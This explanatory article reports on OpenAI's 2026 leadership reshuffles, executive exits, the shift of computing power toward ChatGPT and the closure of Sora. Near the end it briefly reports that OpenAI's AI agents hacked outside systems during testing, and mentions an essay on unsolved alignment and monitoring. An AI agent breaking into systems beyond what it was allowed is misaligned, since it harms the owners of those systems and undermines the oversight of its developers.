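# OpenAI's leadership reorganizations and reported executive rivalries in 2026

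## How OpenAI was run at the start of 2026

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. During 2026 its leaders repeatedly changed who ran research, operations, products, safety, sales and data centers, and more than a dozen senior people left or moved to other jobs. OpenAI was preparing at the time for an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares on a stock exchange. Reporters tied some of the changes to rivalry between executives, often citing anonymous sources.

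Before a company first sells shares to the general public in an IPO, it has to publish a prospectus that sets out its accounts and risks and introduces its directors and top executives. Investors study those executives because a share is a claim on future profits, and a small shareholder has almost no influence over whether the profits arrive. Who runs the company matters more when it is losing money, as OpenAI was. Nusca (2026), in *Things are getting weird on OpenAI’s leadership team*, put its valuation at $852 billion in April and described a listing late in the year as widely expected. The same month, Peers, in *OpenAI’s Never-Ending Soap Opera*, asked readers for the odds of a management shake-up before the company went public.

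### The foundation and the company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the stated mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to pay for the research. On October 28, 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it completed a restructuring. The nonprofit was renamed the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. In *Built to benefit everyone*, board chair Taylor (2025) announced the change and stressed that the nonprofit was still in control.

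The important change for investors was that the new company could issue ordinary shares. Fortune (2025) reported that people saw this as critical for OpenAI to keep raising the billions it needed for models and data centers. It also potentially gave shareholders a larger voice in governing the company.

According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the Group after the restructuring, a stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also got a warrant, which gives it the right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

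The Foundation is not the largest shareholder in the Group, but it controls the company through special voting rights that no other shareholder has. These let it appoint every member of the Group's board and replace any of them at any time. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed OpenAI's original restructuring plan, pointed out that the Foundation's right to dismiss directors, unlike its right to appoint them, is not exclusive, so someone else might be able to remove a director the Foundation wanted to keep. The Foundation has more direct power over safety. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* listed its veto over the release of new models among the terms agreed with the two attorneys general.

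The Foundation and the Group had almost the same directors. Bret Taylor chaired the Foundation's board, and the other members were Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive. All of them except Kolter also sat on the Group's board. Kolter chaired the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI, and attended the Group's board meetings as a non-voting observer. A second Foundation director was due to leave the Group's board within a year.

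A company's board hires and dismisses the chief executive and approves the largest decisions, such as whether to sell shares to the public. The chief executive decides most of the rest, including who leads which team, so Altman or one of his deputies could order nearly all the changes of 2026. The title of president carries no fixed powers. At OpenAI it belonged to Greg Brockman, a co-founder, who according to The Information was reporting to Altman in November 2025 and spending most of his time writing code.

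### Altman's removal and return in 2023

Altman, a former president of the startup investor Y Combinator, had led OpenAI since 2019. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI (2023) announced that its board was removing him as chief executive and as a director. The directors wrote that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and that this had hindered their oversight. They gave no example. The four remaining directors were D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley, Helen Toner and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. They named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chair of the board but expected him to stay on as an employee. TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal* reported that Brockman quit that afternoon. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed reports of three more departures, including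 that of Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

Murati held the post for two days. Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, then held it for two more and, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, threatened to resign unless the board produced evidence of wrongdoing by Altman. By November 20, more than 710 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter asking the directors to resign and to reinstate Altman and Brockman. The Information's *Org Charts* reported that the employees said they would otherwise follow the two to Microsoft. Altman was back within a day, and Brockman also returned. The board had the legal power to dismiss a chief executive, but it could not use that power without losing the staff. Of the four directors who had removed Altman, only D'Angelo was still on the board when OpenAI restructured two years later.

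Neowin's *Thinking Machines Lab CTO Barret Zoph returns to OpenAI in surprise move* cites court documents that describe Murati as a core source of the evidence behind Altman's removal, yet as interim chief Murati pressed for Altman's return. Murati resigned in September 2024, and two other senior people, Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph, left at around the same time. Estrada (2024) wrote that week that executive turnover at OpenAI was high. When the board made Murati interim chief, it said Murati already led research, product and safety, but by the start of 2026 nobody below Altman led all three.

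### A chief operating officer and a second CEO

OpenAI reorganized its management twice in 2025. The first time, Altman announced on March 24, in OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025), that Brad Lightcap would oversee the business and its daily operations, including strategy, partnerships and infrastructure. Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had worked with Altman for nine years, first at Y Combinator and then at OpenAI. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI expands COO’s role as Altman focuses on research and products* (2025) reported that Lightcap would also handle international expansion and the dealings with Microsoft and Apple, and explained the move as part of Altman's shift toward technical work. OpenAI's announcement also made Mark Chen chief research officer and Julia Villagra chief people officer.

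Six weeks later Altman announced a more senior appointment with many of the same responsibilities. OpenAI (2025) published his message to staff on May 7. Fidji Simo would join as CEO of Applications, a new division made up of existing business and operational teams, and would report directly to Altman. Research, computing and safety would continue to report to Altman, who remained chief executive of the whole company. Altman told staff that a leak had forced him to make the announcement a few weeks early.

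Simo had spent a decade at Meta, where, according to Cannes Lions' *Fidji Simo*, she built Facebook's advertising business and later led the Facebook app. She then ran the grocery-delivery company Instacart and took it public. She had joined OpenAI's board in March 2024, according to The Key Executives. Axios' *OpenAI names Instacart's Fidji Simo to run business side* (2025) interpreted the choice as a step toward selling advertisements, which OpenAI had not yet tried. It also said Simo was the second head of a public company to take a job under Altman. The first was Sarah Friar, formerly of the neighborhood network Nextdoor, who had become chief financial officer a year earlier.

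The anonymous and on-the-record accounts agree on why Altman wanted someone else to do this work, which is not true of much that followed in 2026. *OpenAI Hires Instacart CEO Simo For Major Leadership Role*, by Lessin and Efrati, cited two people who had heard Altman express a lack of interest in running the entire company. Altman then told Heath (2025), in *The power shift inside OpenAI*, "I can’t run four companies," referring to a consumer technology company, an infrastructure project, a research lab and a set of newer ventures. Simo said in a Wired interview, excerpted by Parekh in *AI*, that Altman wanted to be free to focus on research and computing.

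Simo started in August 2025, and much of the existing management moved under her. Heath listed the people she was expected to oversee: Lightcap, Friar, product chief Kevin Weil, engineering head Srinivas Narayanan, and the leaders of marketing, policy, legal and human resources. The reporting lines were not yet final, and he warned that the team would be hard to manage, since Lightcap was close to Altman and both Weil and Friar had been chief executives themselves. Simo's arrival put a superior between Lightcap and Altman less than five months after Altman had handed Lightcap the company's daily operations.

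Some of the expected reporting lines soon changed. In September Weil moved to the research side to start a team on AI for science, and his product staff, including Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, began reporting directly to Simo. OpenAI also bought Statsig, which makes tools for testing software products, and its founder, Vijaye Raji, became chief technology officer of Applications. He would run engineering for ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and report to Simo, according to OpenAI's *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig*. Narayanan took charge of technology for business customers, under Lightcap.

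OpenAI (2025) made its last big hire of the year on December 9, when it named Denise Dresser chief revenue officer. She would be responsible for revenue from business customers worldwide, and eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Former Slack CEO* (2025) reported that she, too, would answer to Lightcap. Dresser had been chief executive of Slack, the workplace messaging service, after more than a decade running sales teams at its parent company, Salesforce. She was OpenAI's first revenue chief, and Associated Press' *Slack CEO leaves Salesforce to become OpenAI’s first revenue chief* (2025) reported her appointment alongside the company's multibillion-dollar losses.

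It is unclear how much independence Simo had. In a Business Insider interview quoted by Daring Fireball's *Business Insider Profiles Fidji Simo, OpenAI’s ‘CEO of Applications’* (2026), she said she had a chief executive's responsibilities so that she could run her part of the company "with autonomy". She said Altman deferred to her where he had no strong view and debated the matter with her where he did. The Daring Fireball post was skeptical, arguing that companies with two chief executives rarely work and that the exceptions have two equals, which Simo and Altman did not seem to be. Formally, they were not equals, since she reported to him and the May message kept him closely involved in key decisions. But her part of the company had nearly two-thirds of OpenAI's employees, according to Fortune's *Fidji Simo*.

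### Who reported to whom in January 2026

Simo began OpenAI's first reorganization of 2026 in January. Zoph, who had left OpenAI in 2024 and helped Murati found the startup Thinking Machines Lab, returned in the middle of the month with two colleagues. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026) reported that he would answer directly to Simo. About a week later, Simo sent staff a memo, which The Information obtained and Goldman (2026) summarized in *OpenAI’s former head of sales is entering VC*. She put Zoph in charge of selling AI products to businesses and gave advertising to Raji. ChatGPT, Codex, the business products and advertising would each have a general manager, to bring research, product and engineering closer together. Lightcap kept the commercial functions but gave up product and engineering for business customers, which he had held for less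 than a year.

OpenAI's reporting structure at the start of 2026 has to be pieced together from announcements and press reports from the previous five months. Altman ran the company, and Simo and Brockman reported to him. Brockman wrote code and oversaw Stargate, OpenAI's program of giant data centers. In August, Heath had also expected Altman's direct reports to include Chen as chief research officer, Pachocki, by now chief scientist, Peter Welinder for consumer hardware and Johannes Heidecke for safety. These four are less certain because they rest on that forecast, though it fits Altman's promise in May to keep research, computing and safety for himself. Brockman and Pachocki were reportedly among those who quit when the board dismissed Altman in 2023.

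Simo oversaw the products and the business. Turley ran ChatGPT, Zoph led the push into businesses, and Raji ran engineering and advertising. Friar, the finance chief, had also reported to Simo since August 2025. Nusca found this odd and asked whether a finance chief should report to anyone but the chief executive. Heath had expected Simo's group to include the heads of marketing, policy, legal and human resources as well. Lightcap, still chief operating officer, was also in the group and oversaw Dresser and the sales organization.

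## Research staff and computing power are moved toward ChatGPT

When Altman put Simo in charge of the products and the business in 2025, he kept control of research. Chen, the chief research officer, and Pachocki, the chief scientist, ran it under him. OODA Loop's *The two people shaping the future of OpenAI’s research* called them the company's "twin heads of research". In March 2025, OpenAI described Chen's job as covering both the capability and the safety of new models. At the start of 2026, a senior researcher left after disagreeing with Pachocki over what to study, and other employees complained that OpenAI was giving too few resources to any research that did not help ChatGPT.

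### The "code red" of December 2025

The push to improve ChatGPT had started a month earlier, at the beginning of December 2025, when Altman declared a "code red" over the chatbot in a memo to employees. The Information first reported the memo, and Reuters' *OpenAI to improve ChatGPT and delay initiatives like advertising, report says* (2025) relayed the story. Google had recently released Gemini 3, which beat OpenAI's best model on independent benchmark tests.

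OpenAI put off commercial projects, which The Decoder listed as advertising, AI agents for shopping and health, and Pulse, a service that writes personalized briefings. The resources would go to the model's behavior in ChatGPT and, more urgently, to image generation, because Google had also released a powerful image model, Nano Banana Pro.

In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025), Chen said that OpenAI's leaders had declared code reds before, telling staff to drop lower-priority tasks and concentrate on a single goal. Employees who talked to reporters two months later described a change that had lasted longer and also affected research, whereas Chen had made the code red sound temporary and mostly a matter for the product teams.

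### Which projects lost computing power

On February 3, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental research to large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and power ChatGPT. The article, which The Irish Times also ran as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, cited ten current and former employees.

Researchers at OpenAI have to apply to top executives for computing "credits" to start a project. Multiple people close to the company said that in recent months executives had often refused requests from researchers outside language models, or granted them too little to test an idea properly. The teams behind Sora, which generates video, and DALL-E, which generates images, felt neglected. One person said that OpenAI had wound down other projects unrelated to language models over the past year. Others said that it had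 reorganized its teams around ChatGPT, but the article names no manager who gained or lost a team.

One former senior employee said OpenAI was willing in theory to do other kinds of research, but that anyone who tried felt like "a second-class citizen to the main bets". Another person familiar with OpenAI's research ambitions said the company now treated language models as an engineering problem and was getting large gains by scaling up computing power, data and algorithms. For people outside the central teams, the person said, work had become "increasingly political".

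Computing power matters this much because AI researchers can prove very little without it. To test a new training method, they have to train a model with it, and a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. A researcher with too few computing credits therefore can't get the results needed to justify a request for more.

Even the richest AI labs are short of computing power. In the Fortune article *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, Kahn and Goldman (2026) suggested that access to computing power may have been a significant reason employees left Thinking Machines for OpenAI in January, since new labs do not have vast computing clusters. A former researcher gave them a simpler reason, that OpenAI was offering "insane packages". But established labs also complain about computing power, saying they don't have enough data centers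 to do blue-sky research, train the next version of their models and run the current version for customers at the same time. OpenAI's executives could more easily tell a researcher to wait than tell hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users to do so.

Researchers also began to use far more computing power in their daily work. According to Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, the median OpenAI researcher made modest use of coding agents at the start of the year. By mid-August, the median researcher's daily use of AI models cost more than $600 at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. For each of the heaviest tenth of users in the research organization, it cost more than $7,000 a day.

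Chen rejected the employees' description. In a statement to the Financial Times, he said that "long-term, foundational research" still took up most of OpenAI's computing power and investment, and that researchers were working on hundreds of projects they had proposed themselves, on questions beyond any single product. He added that putting research into products improved the science because researchers learned faster what worked.

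Both sides may have been right. The employees complained about the treatment of work outside language models, and Chen did not say in his statement how much computing power that work received. Much research on language models is also long-term. Chen named an "automated researcher" as the aim of OpenAI's long-term plan, and language models are the obvious route to one. If OpenAI counts language-model research as foundational, it could give most of its computing power to research and still turn down nearly everyone who works on something else.

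The image team's complaint is harder to reconcile with the code red, which was supposed to favor image generation. The team may have been describing the months before December. OpenAI kept working on images where they could help ChatGPT. The Information later reported that OpenAI seemed to be testing a new image model with some ChatGPT users, and wrote that the model could help the chatbot reach a billion weekly users. Video did not recover in the same way, and OpenAI decided in the spring to close the Sora app.

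### Jerry Tworek and Jakub Pachocki

The best-known researcher to leave was Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research who had spent nearly seven years at OpenAI. He had been a key figure in building GPT-4, ChatGPT and the company's first coding models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*. Most recently he had run the team for reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, and he was in the core group behind the first of them, o1, and its successor o3.

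Tworek wanted to work on continuous learning, the ability of a model to keep learning from new data without losing what it already knows. Today's language models mostly lack this ability. They do most of their learning before release, and they tend to lose some of what they knew when developers train them further on new material. A model that could learn continuously might learn a job the way a new employee does.

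According to people close to Tworek, he asked OpenAI's leadership for more computing power and staff, and they turned him down. He kept appealing, and the disagreement ended in what The Irish Times called a stand-off with Pachocki. People familiar with the dispute said Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought the basic design of OpenAI's existing language models was more promising.

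Tworek announced in early January that he was leaving. He told his team that he wanted to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI". Panda (2026) reported in *OpenAI reasoning chief Jerry Tworek quits after 7 years* that Tworek also wrote in a public post on X that his research plans did not fit the company's current priorities and that the decision was emotional. The Decoder interpreted the remark about hard-to-do research as a dig at Altman's focus on products and revenue.

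That reading doesn't fit the reported dispute very well. Tworek had led some of OpenAI's most successful work on language models, so he was not one of the neglected researchers at the edges. The objection that people attributed to Pachocki was scientific. The two men seem to have disagreed about which long-term research would succeed, and Pachocki, as chief scientist, was responsible for making that judgment. A shortage of computing power would have made the disagreement worse, since supporting Tworek's idea meant taking capacity from other work. Tworek's words support the claim that OpenAI would not back his research, but the accounts of refused requests and a stand-off come from unnamed people, some of them on his side.

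The Financial Times linked two other departures to the change in strategy, though the connection is weaker in both cases. Andrea Vallone, who led research on model policy, joined Anthropic, a rival AI company, in January. Two people familiar with her exit said OpenAI had given her the "impossible" task of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. Vallone did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left in 2025 after suggesting that OpenAI's economic research was shifting from impartial work toward promoting the company. Neither complaint is about computing power, but both describe research that had become awkward for a company selling a popular product.

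### Whether ChatGPT's users wanted a better model

Putting so much into language models for ChatGPT also had a practical drawback, because many users did not seem to notice the improvements. In *How OpenAI's Organizational Problems Hurt ChatGPT*, The Information reported that usage used to surge after every big upgrade to the underlying AI, as people quickly found ways to get more out of it. Over the course of a year, some employees saw that pattern change. ChatGPT was still attracting users, but several employees said most of them did not seem to care that the model had become more intelligent or could now do in-depth research and calculations.

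The article blamed the company's organization and pictured Simo, Altman and Chen at the top. The problem may have arisen because Chen's researchers determined what the models could do, Simo's product staff determined how ChatGPT used them, and only Altman had authority over both. Researchers could make a model better at hard mathematics without anyone having to show that ordinary users would benefit. The general managers Simo appointed in January were meant to close this gap.

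The Financial Times wrote that many investors were unconcerned about OpenAI falling behind in the race for the best model, though it quoted only one, Jenny Xiao, a partner at Leonis Capital and a former OpenAI researcher. Xiao said that asking who had the best model was "the wrong question". In her view, OpenAI was turning its technical lead into lock-in, because people who habitually use ChatGPT are unlikely to switch. She thought this protected the business better than a research advantage that a rival can overtake.

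The employees' observation partly supports Xiao, because users who do not notice that a model is smarter have little reason to switch to it. But Altman seems not to have relied on habit to keep users, since he declared the code red about two weeks after Google's release. A former employee also told the Financial Times that it was widely agreed Google and Anthropic had stronger models, so OpenAI could not risk slowing down.

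OpenAI had also aimed for a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, but it missed that target and stayed between 900 million and a billion for months. On July 28, 2026, seven months after the deadline, The Information reported that ChatGPT was close to a billion. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* put the total at 1.2 billion weekly users in late September. Growth had resumed by then, but OpenAI had released new models and changed its products in the meantime, so it's unclear from these numbers whether moving computing power in the winter had helped.

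### Research leaders for the rest of the year

Several people who ran smaller research groups left in the following months. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses three executives in one swoop*, when Kevin Weil left, the company split OpenAI for Science, the group he had started the previous September, among other research teams. It also moved the group's science tool, Prism, and the people who made it to Codex. Bill Peebles, who led research on Sora, left at the same time, a month after OpenAI decided to close the app.

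*OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, added Joanne Jang, the head of OpenAI Labs, to the list in July. It counted at least 11 departures of executives and project leaders across the company since April, and attributed them to an earlier decision to concentrate resources on business customers and revenue. The order of events fits that explanation reasonably well for Weil and Peebles, whose projects were among the "side quests", OpenAI's phrase for work outside its main business, that the company cut back in the spring.

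OpenAI was hiring senior researchers as well as losing them. In June, *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reported that the company had recruited a prominent researcher who had led Meta's Superintelligence Labs. OpenAI also closed its mission alignment team. In July, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company had merged safety and research under a new vice president.

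Chen and Pachocki stayed throughout. On September 6, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Pachocki published an essay as chief scientist, *An Alien Mind*. He argued that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI systems to act as their makers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Pachocki, who had backed language models over Tworek's alternative in the winter, wanted the industry to be ready to slow their development, and he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the labs had shared safety standards. As Constantin noted, Altman reposted the essay and called it important, so it was not an open break with the chief executive.

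Chen was still research chief at the end of that month. Newsroom America summarized an MIT Technology Review report in which he defended OpenAI's safety record after its AI agents hacked outside systems. Chen blamed the incidents on one cluster of flawed testing and said OpenAI had paused training of its latest model. Both men therefore kept their posts until at least September 2026. No later report confirms that they still held them in December, although it would have been major news if either had left a company about to sell shares.

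## The April reshuffle of operations, marketing and products

On April 3, 2026, Simo sent staff a memo announcing changes to the jobs of several of OpenAI's top business executives. Brad Lightcap stopped being chief operating officer. Kate Rouch, the chief marketing officer, stepped down to recover from cancer, and Simo went on medical leave. Illness explains part of the reshuffle, but OpenAI had also spent the previous month cutting products, and Brockman had started to take over some of Simo's work two weeks before the memo.

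### The order to stop side quests

In the second week of March, Simo told a company-wide meeting that OpenAI had to concentrate on coding tools and business customers. "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests," she said, according to the Wall Street Journal, which first reported the story on March 16. Peers, in *OpenAI, Musk and Focus*, placed the meeting in the week before that report.

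Simo announced the order, but she did not decide alone what to close. Arámburo (2026) reported in *OpenAI to cut back on side projects to focus on core business* that Simo told staff Altman, Chen and other leaders were still working out which areas to cut and would tell employees in the coming weeks. OpenAI declined to comment. Simo could not have closed everything on her own authority, because the team that ran Sora, one of OpenAI's best-known products, belonged to the research organization, which reported to Altman.

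In 2025 OpenAI had released the Sora app, a web browser called Atlas and shopping features for ChatGPT, and it was also working on a device with Jony Ive, Apple's former chief designer. Altman had compared developing so many products to "betting on a series of startups". Current and former employees said the strategy was hard to follow and that computing power was often moved between teams at short notice, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to merge ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas browser into a single desktop superapp* (2026).

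Anthropic had released far fewer products than OpenAI but was winning over programmers and businesses with two of them, Claude Code and Cowork. Simo called Anthropic's success a "wake-up call" and said OpenAI was acting as if it were under a code red. The rival in December's code red had been Google, but three months later it was Anthropic, and OpenAI most wanted companies as customers.

On March 19, OpenAI confirmed that it would combine ChatGPT, Codex and Atlas into one desktop program, which it called a "superapp". Simo told employees in a note that the company had been "spreading our efforts across too many apps and stacks". According to The American Bazaar, a company spokesperson said that Brockman would temporarily oversee the product overhaul and related organizational changes, while Simo would lead the sales team bringing the app to market. OpenAI had therefore put Brockman in charge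 of rebuilding its main products before it announced Simo's leave.

Several consumer projects ended or shrank in the following days. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) listed three: Sora; an "adult mode" that would have let ChatGPT write erotica; and Instant Checkout, which let people buy things inside the chatbot. OpenAI scaled back the shopping feature and began to move away from handling purchases itself. The company said it made these changes to avoid distractions and put more into what was working.

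That explanation doesn't fully account for why OpenAI dropped adult mode. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reported that OpenAI had already delayed the feature twice. OpenAI had also struggled in testing to remove references to bestiality and incest, according to a Financial Times report that Axios cited. It might well have dropped adult mode even if Simo had never mentioned side quests.

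OpenAI also kept taking on new projects, including one with no obvious benefit to coding or business customers. On April 2, the day before her memo, Simo announced that the company was buying TBPN, an online talk show. She wrote that OpenAI wanted to help create a place for constructive conversation about the changes AI brings.

### The end of Sora

OpenAI first showed its Sora video model in February 2024. In September 2025 it released an app in which people could put their own faces into short AI-generated videos and share them. The app reached the top of Apple's App Store within a week, but according to *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI’s Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT* (Jin and Toonkel, 2026), it peaked at about a million users worldwide and then dropped below 500,000.

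Many more people tried the Sora app than kept using it. *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026) reports that the research firm Sensor Tower counted 6.1 million downloads in November but only 1.4 million in February, even though OpenAI had been bringing the app to new countries.

One person familiar with the matter told Jin and Toonkel that Sora was losing roughly a million dollars a day. That would be about $365 million a year, less than 3% of the $13.1 billion in revenue that OpenAI reported for 2025 (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI was also completing a funding round of more than $120 billion. It could have afforded to keep Sora going for some time if money had been the only problem.

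Sora's use of chips was the more serious problem. OpenAI's researchers can see on an internal dashboard how the company divides its AI chips between teams, and some were surprised by how many Sora had. The app earned little, and the work did not improve the language models. The Financial Times, however, reported in February that the Sora team felt neglected. Both accounts could be true, because video models cost far more to train than language models, and an allocation that looked generous to colleagues may still have been too small to build the next version.

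In March, the Sora team was about to start training a new model to generate videos inside ChatGPT. OpenAI was also a few weeks from finishing a model code-named Spud, and the company needed computing power for the coding and business products that would run on Spud. OpenAI canceled the video model after working out what it would cost.

On March 24, Altman told staff that OpenAI would close all products that used its video models, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in PetaPixel's *OpenAI Kills Sora and Loses Disney’s $1B Investment* (2026). The decision came suddenly. The Decoder had reported on March 17 that OpenAI planned to move video generation into ChatGPT, and on March 23 the company published advice on using Sora safely.

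Sora's closure hurt Disney, among others. In December, Disney had agreed to license more than 200 characters for use in Sora and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. A source told Axios that no money had changed hands (*OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, 2026). Disney had also been about to introduce a business version of Sora for its own marketing and special effects, and it was discussing using ChatGPT across the company. Many Disney executives learned of the closure less than an hour before the public did. OpenAI had closed Sora partly to win more business customers, but the decision damaged its relationship with Disney, a very large customer.

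Altman said he loved Sora but that "we need to concentrate our compute and our product capacity" on automated researchers and companies, according to Boing Boing's *OpenAI pulls plug on Sora after realizing it built a money incinerator*. In a note to employees, he praised their willingness to make difficult trade-offs. The research team kept working on models that simulate the physical world, now for robotics. OpenAI shut the Sora app on April 26 and planned to end outside developers' access on September 24, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

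### Simo's memo of April 3

In mid-March, reporters still called Simo CEO of Applications, but by the time OpenAI closed Sora she was CEO of AGI deployment. Deployment means making a model available to users. Her duties do not seem to have changed with the title, since she still led the same commercial, marketing and product teams when she wrote the April memo.

*OpenAI's AGI boss is taking a leave of absence* (Field, 2026) printed Simo's memo in full. She wrote that Lightcap had "decided to transition into a new role focused on special projects" and would report to Altman. The role included an effort called DeployCo. Bloomberg's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (2026) described one of Lightcap's main tasks as overseeing a joint venture with private equity firms to sell software to businesses.

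Private equity firms own many companies, so one agreement can give an AI lab access to dozens of potential customers. According to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026), AI labs make such deals hoping that these companies will come to depend on their models and buy more as they grow. The venture was reportedly valued at $10 billion before new investment.

Dresser, whom OpenAI had hired four months earlier, remained chief revenue officer but would report to Simo instead of Lightcap. She also took over most of Lightcap's work. The rest, OpenAI's work with governments and its OpenAI for Countries program of partnerships with national governments, went to the strategy organization under chief strategy officer Jason Kwon. Simo did not name a new chief operating officer.

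Rouch stepped down as marketing chief but stayed at the company. Simo wrote that Rouch planned to return to "a different, more narrowly scoped role" when her health allowed. Gary Briggs, a former marketing chief at Meta who had covered for Rouch during an earlier leave, took over until OpenAI could hire a successor. OpenAI's communications chief, Hannah Wong, had left in January.

Simo ended by announcing that she would be away "for the next several weeks" because of a neuroimmune condition, which Axios identified as postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome (POTS). POTS causes an abnormally fast heartbeat on standing, often with dizziness and exhaustion. Simo had relapsed a few weeks before she joined OpenAI and had since put off tests and treatments to avoid missing a day of work. In her absence, Brockman would handle products, and Kwon, Friar and Dresser would run the business side.

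| Area | Before the memo | After the memo | Reason Simo gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and other commercial teams | Lightcap, with Dresser under him | Dresser, reporting to Simo | Lightcap's change of role |
| Governments and OpenAI for Countries | Lightcap | Kwon's strategy organization | Lightcap's change of role |
| Complex deals, including DeployCo | Lightcap, reporting to Simo | Lightcap, reporting to Altman | To let him concentrate on them |
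| Marketing | Rouch, in Simo's organization | Briggs as interim head, reporting to Kwon | Rouch's cancer recovery |
| Products | Simo, with Brockman temporarily leading the overhaul | Brockman, during Simo's leave | Simo's illness |
| Business side as a whole | Simo | Kwon, Friar and Dresser together | Simo's illness |

Four executives now covered Simo's job, which *Fidji Simo’s medical leave from OpenAI* (Hinchliffe, 2026) singled out for its breadth. Simo did not put any of the three on the business side in charge of the other two. Dresser's position was especially odd because her new boss was going on leave.

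OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann told Field that the company had a strong leadership team and could keep going "with continuity and momentum".

### Which changes came from illness

Rouch wrote on LinkedIn that she was stepping down to focus on her cancer recovery, and Simo called it "an agonizing decision for her". Simo did not say why she moved marketing to Kwon. She may have done so because she would not be there to supervise an interim marketing chief.

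Simo's leave was also medical. The reason Brockman took over products is less clear, because he was already leading the overhaul by March 19. The most obvious explanation for that earlier step is strategy, since the superapp depended on turning Codex into a general assistant and Brockman was an engineer, but Simo's health may also have played a part. In the memo, which she sent during a company break, she wrote that the past month had been particularly rough and that she had first taken time off, for medical tests, two weeks before the break. That would put the tests at about the time OpenAI announced Brockman's temporary role, though the company did not connect the two.

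Neither Simo nor OpenAI attributed Lightcap's move to anyone's health. The move fits the strategy, because the private equity venture was a way to reach business customers and Lightcap had long experience with large deals. After about eight months under Simo, he reported to Altman again, but this gain was much smaller than the loss of the sales organization and the daily operations that Altman had given him in March 2025.

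The timing makes the move hard to see as a routine reassignment. A chief operating officer is the obvious choice to run a business while its head is ill, and Lightcap had been at OpenAI since 2018. But Simo announced that he was leaving the post in the same memo that announced her own leave, and she divided the work among three other people. Altman and Simo may have settled the change before she knew she would need time off, or they may no longer have wanted him in that position. Simo's statement that he "decided" on the new role fits either explanation, since executives who lose a job often get the same polite wording.

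Simo left OpenAI in July, three months after the reshuffle. In August, Lightcap left and Dresser lost the revenue job. Lightcap had built the first versions of the company's finance, legal, human resources and sales teams, according to his farewell message in Fortune (2026).

### Three exits on April 17

Two weeks after the memo, Kevin Weil, Bill Peebles and Srinivas Narayanan announced on the same Friday that they were leaving. Quartz reported the three departures together and tied them to OpenAI closing side projects before a possible IPO. The connection is clear for Weil and likely for Peebles, but little evidence supports it for Narayanan.

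Weil wrote that it was his last day "as OpenAI for Science is being decentralized into other research teams". According to WIRED's *OpenAI Executive Kevin Weil Is Leaving the Company*, the staff of the seven-month-old group went to product, research and infrastructure teams. OpenAI also closed Prism, a web app for scientists that it had launched in January, and reassigned its team of roughly ten people to Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, to build Prism's features into the Codex desktop app.

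OpenAI cut the separate science division that Weil had run, which had its own product, but continued to work on science. On the day Weil left, it announced GPT-Rosalind, a series of models for life sciences research, and a spokesperson said the company was still committed to speeding up scientific discovery. In August, Brockman made Joy Jiao, who had joined in 2022, head of life sciences, according to Axios' *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence* (2026).

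Sottiaux said in *Meet the OpenAI Engineer Leading ChatGPT's Biggest Transformation Yet* that the superapp had received more resources as OpenAI shut other projects. The core team was still small, and his whole Codex team had only about 40 people two months before the article appeared.

Peebles seems to have had more choice about leaving than Weil. OpenAI had closed the Sora app but kept its research team, so he could presumably have stayed to work on simulation and robotics. In 2025, OpenAI had given him a raise to keep him after Meta tried to hire him. In his farewell post, Peebles credited Sora with prompting a wave of investment in AI video and argued that this kind of research needs protection from a company's main product priorities. OpenAI had just done the opposite, which suggests that he left over the new strategy as well as the loss of the app, though he did not say so outright.

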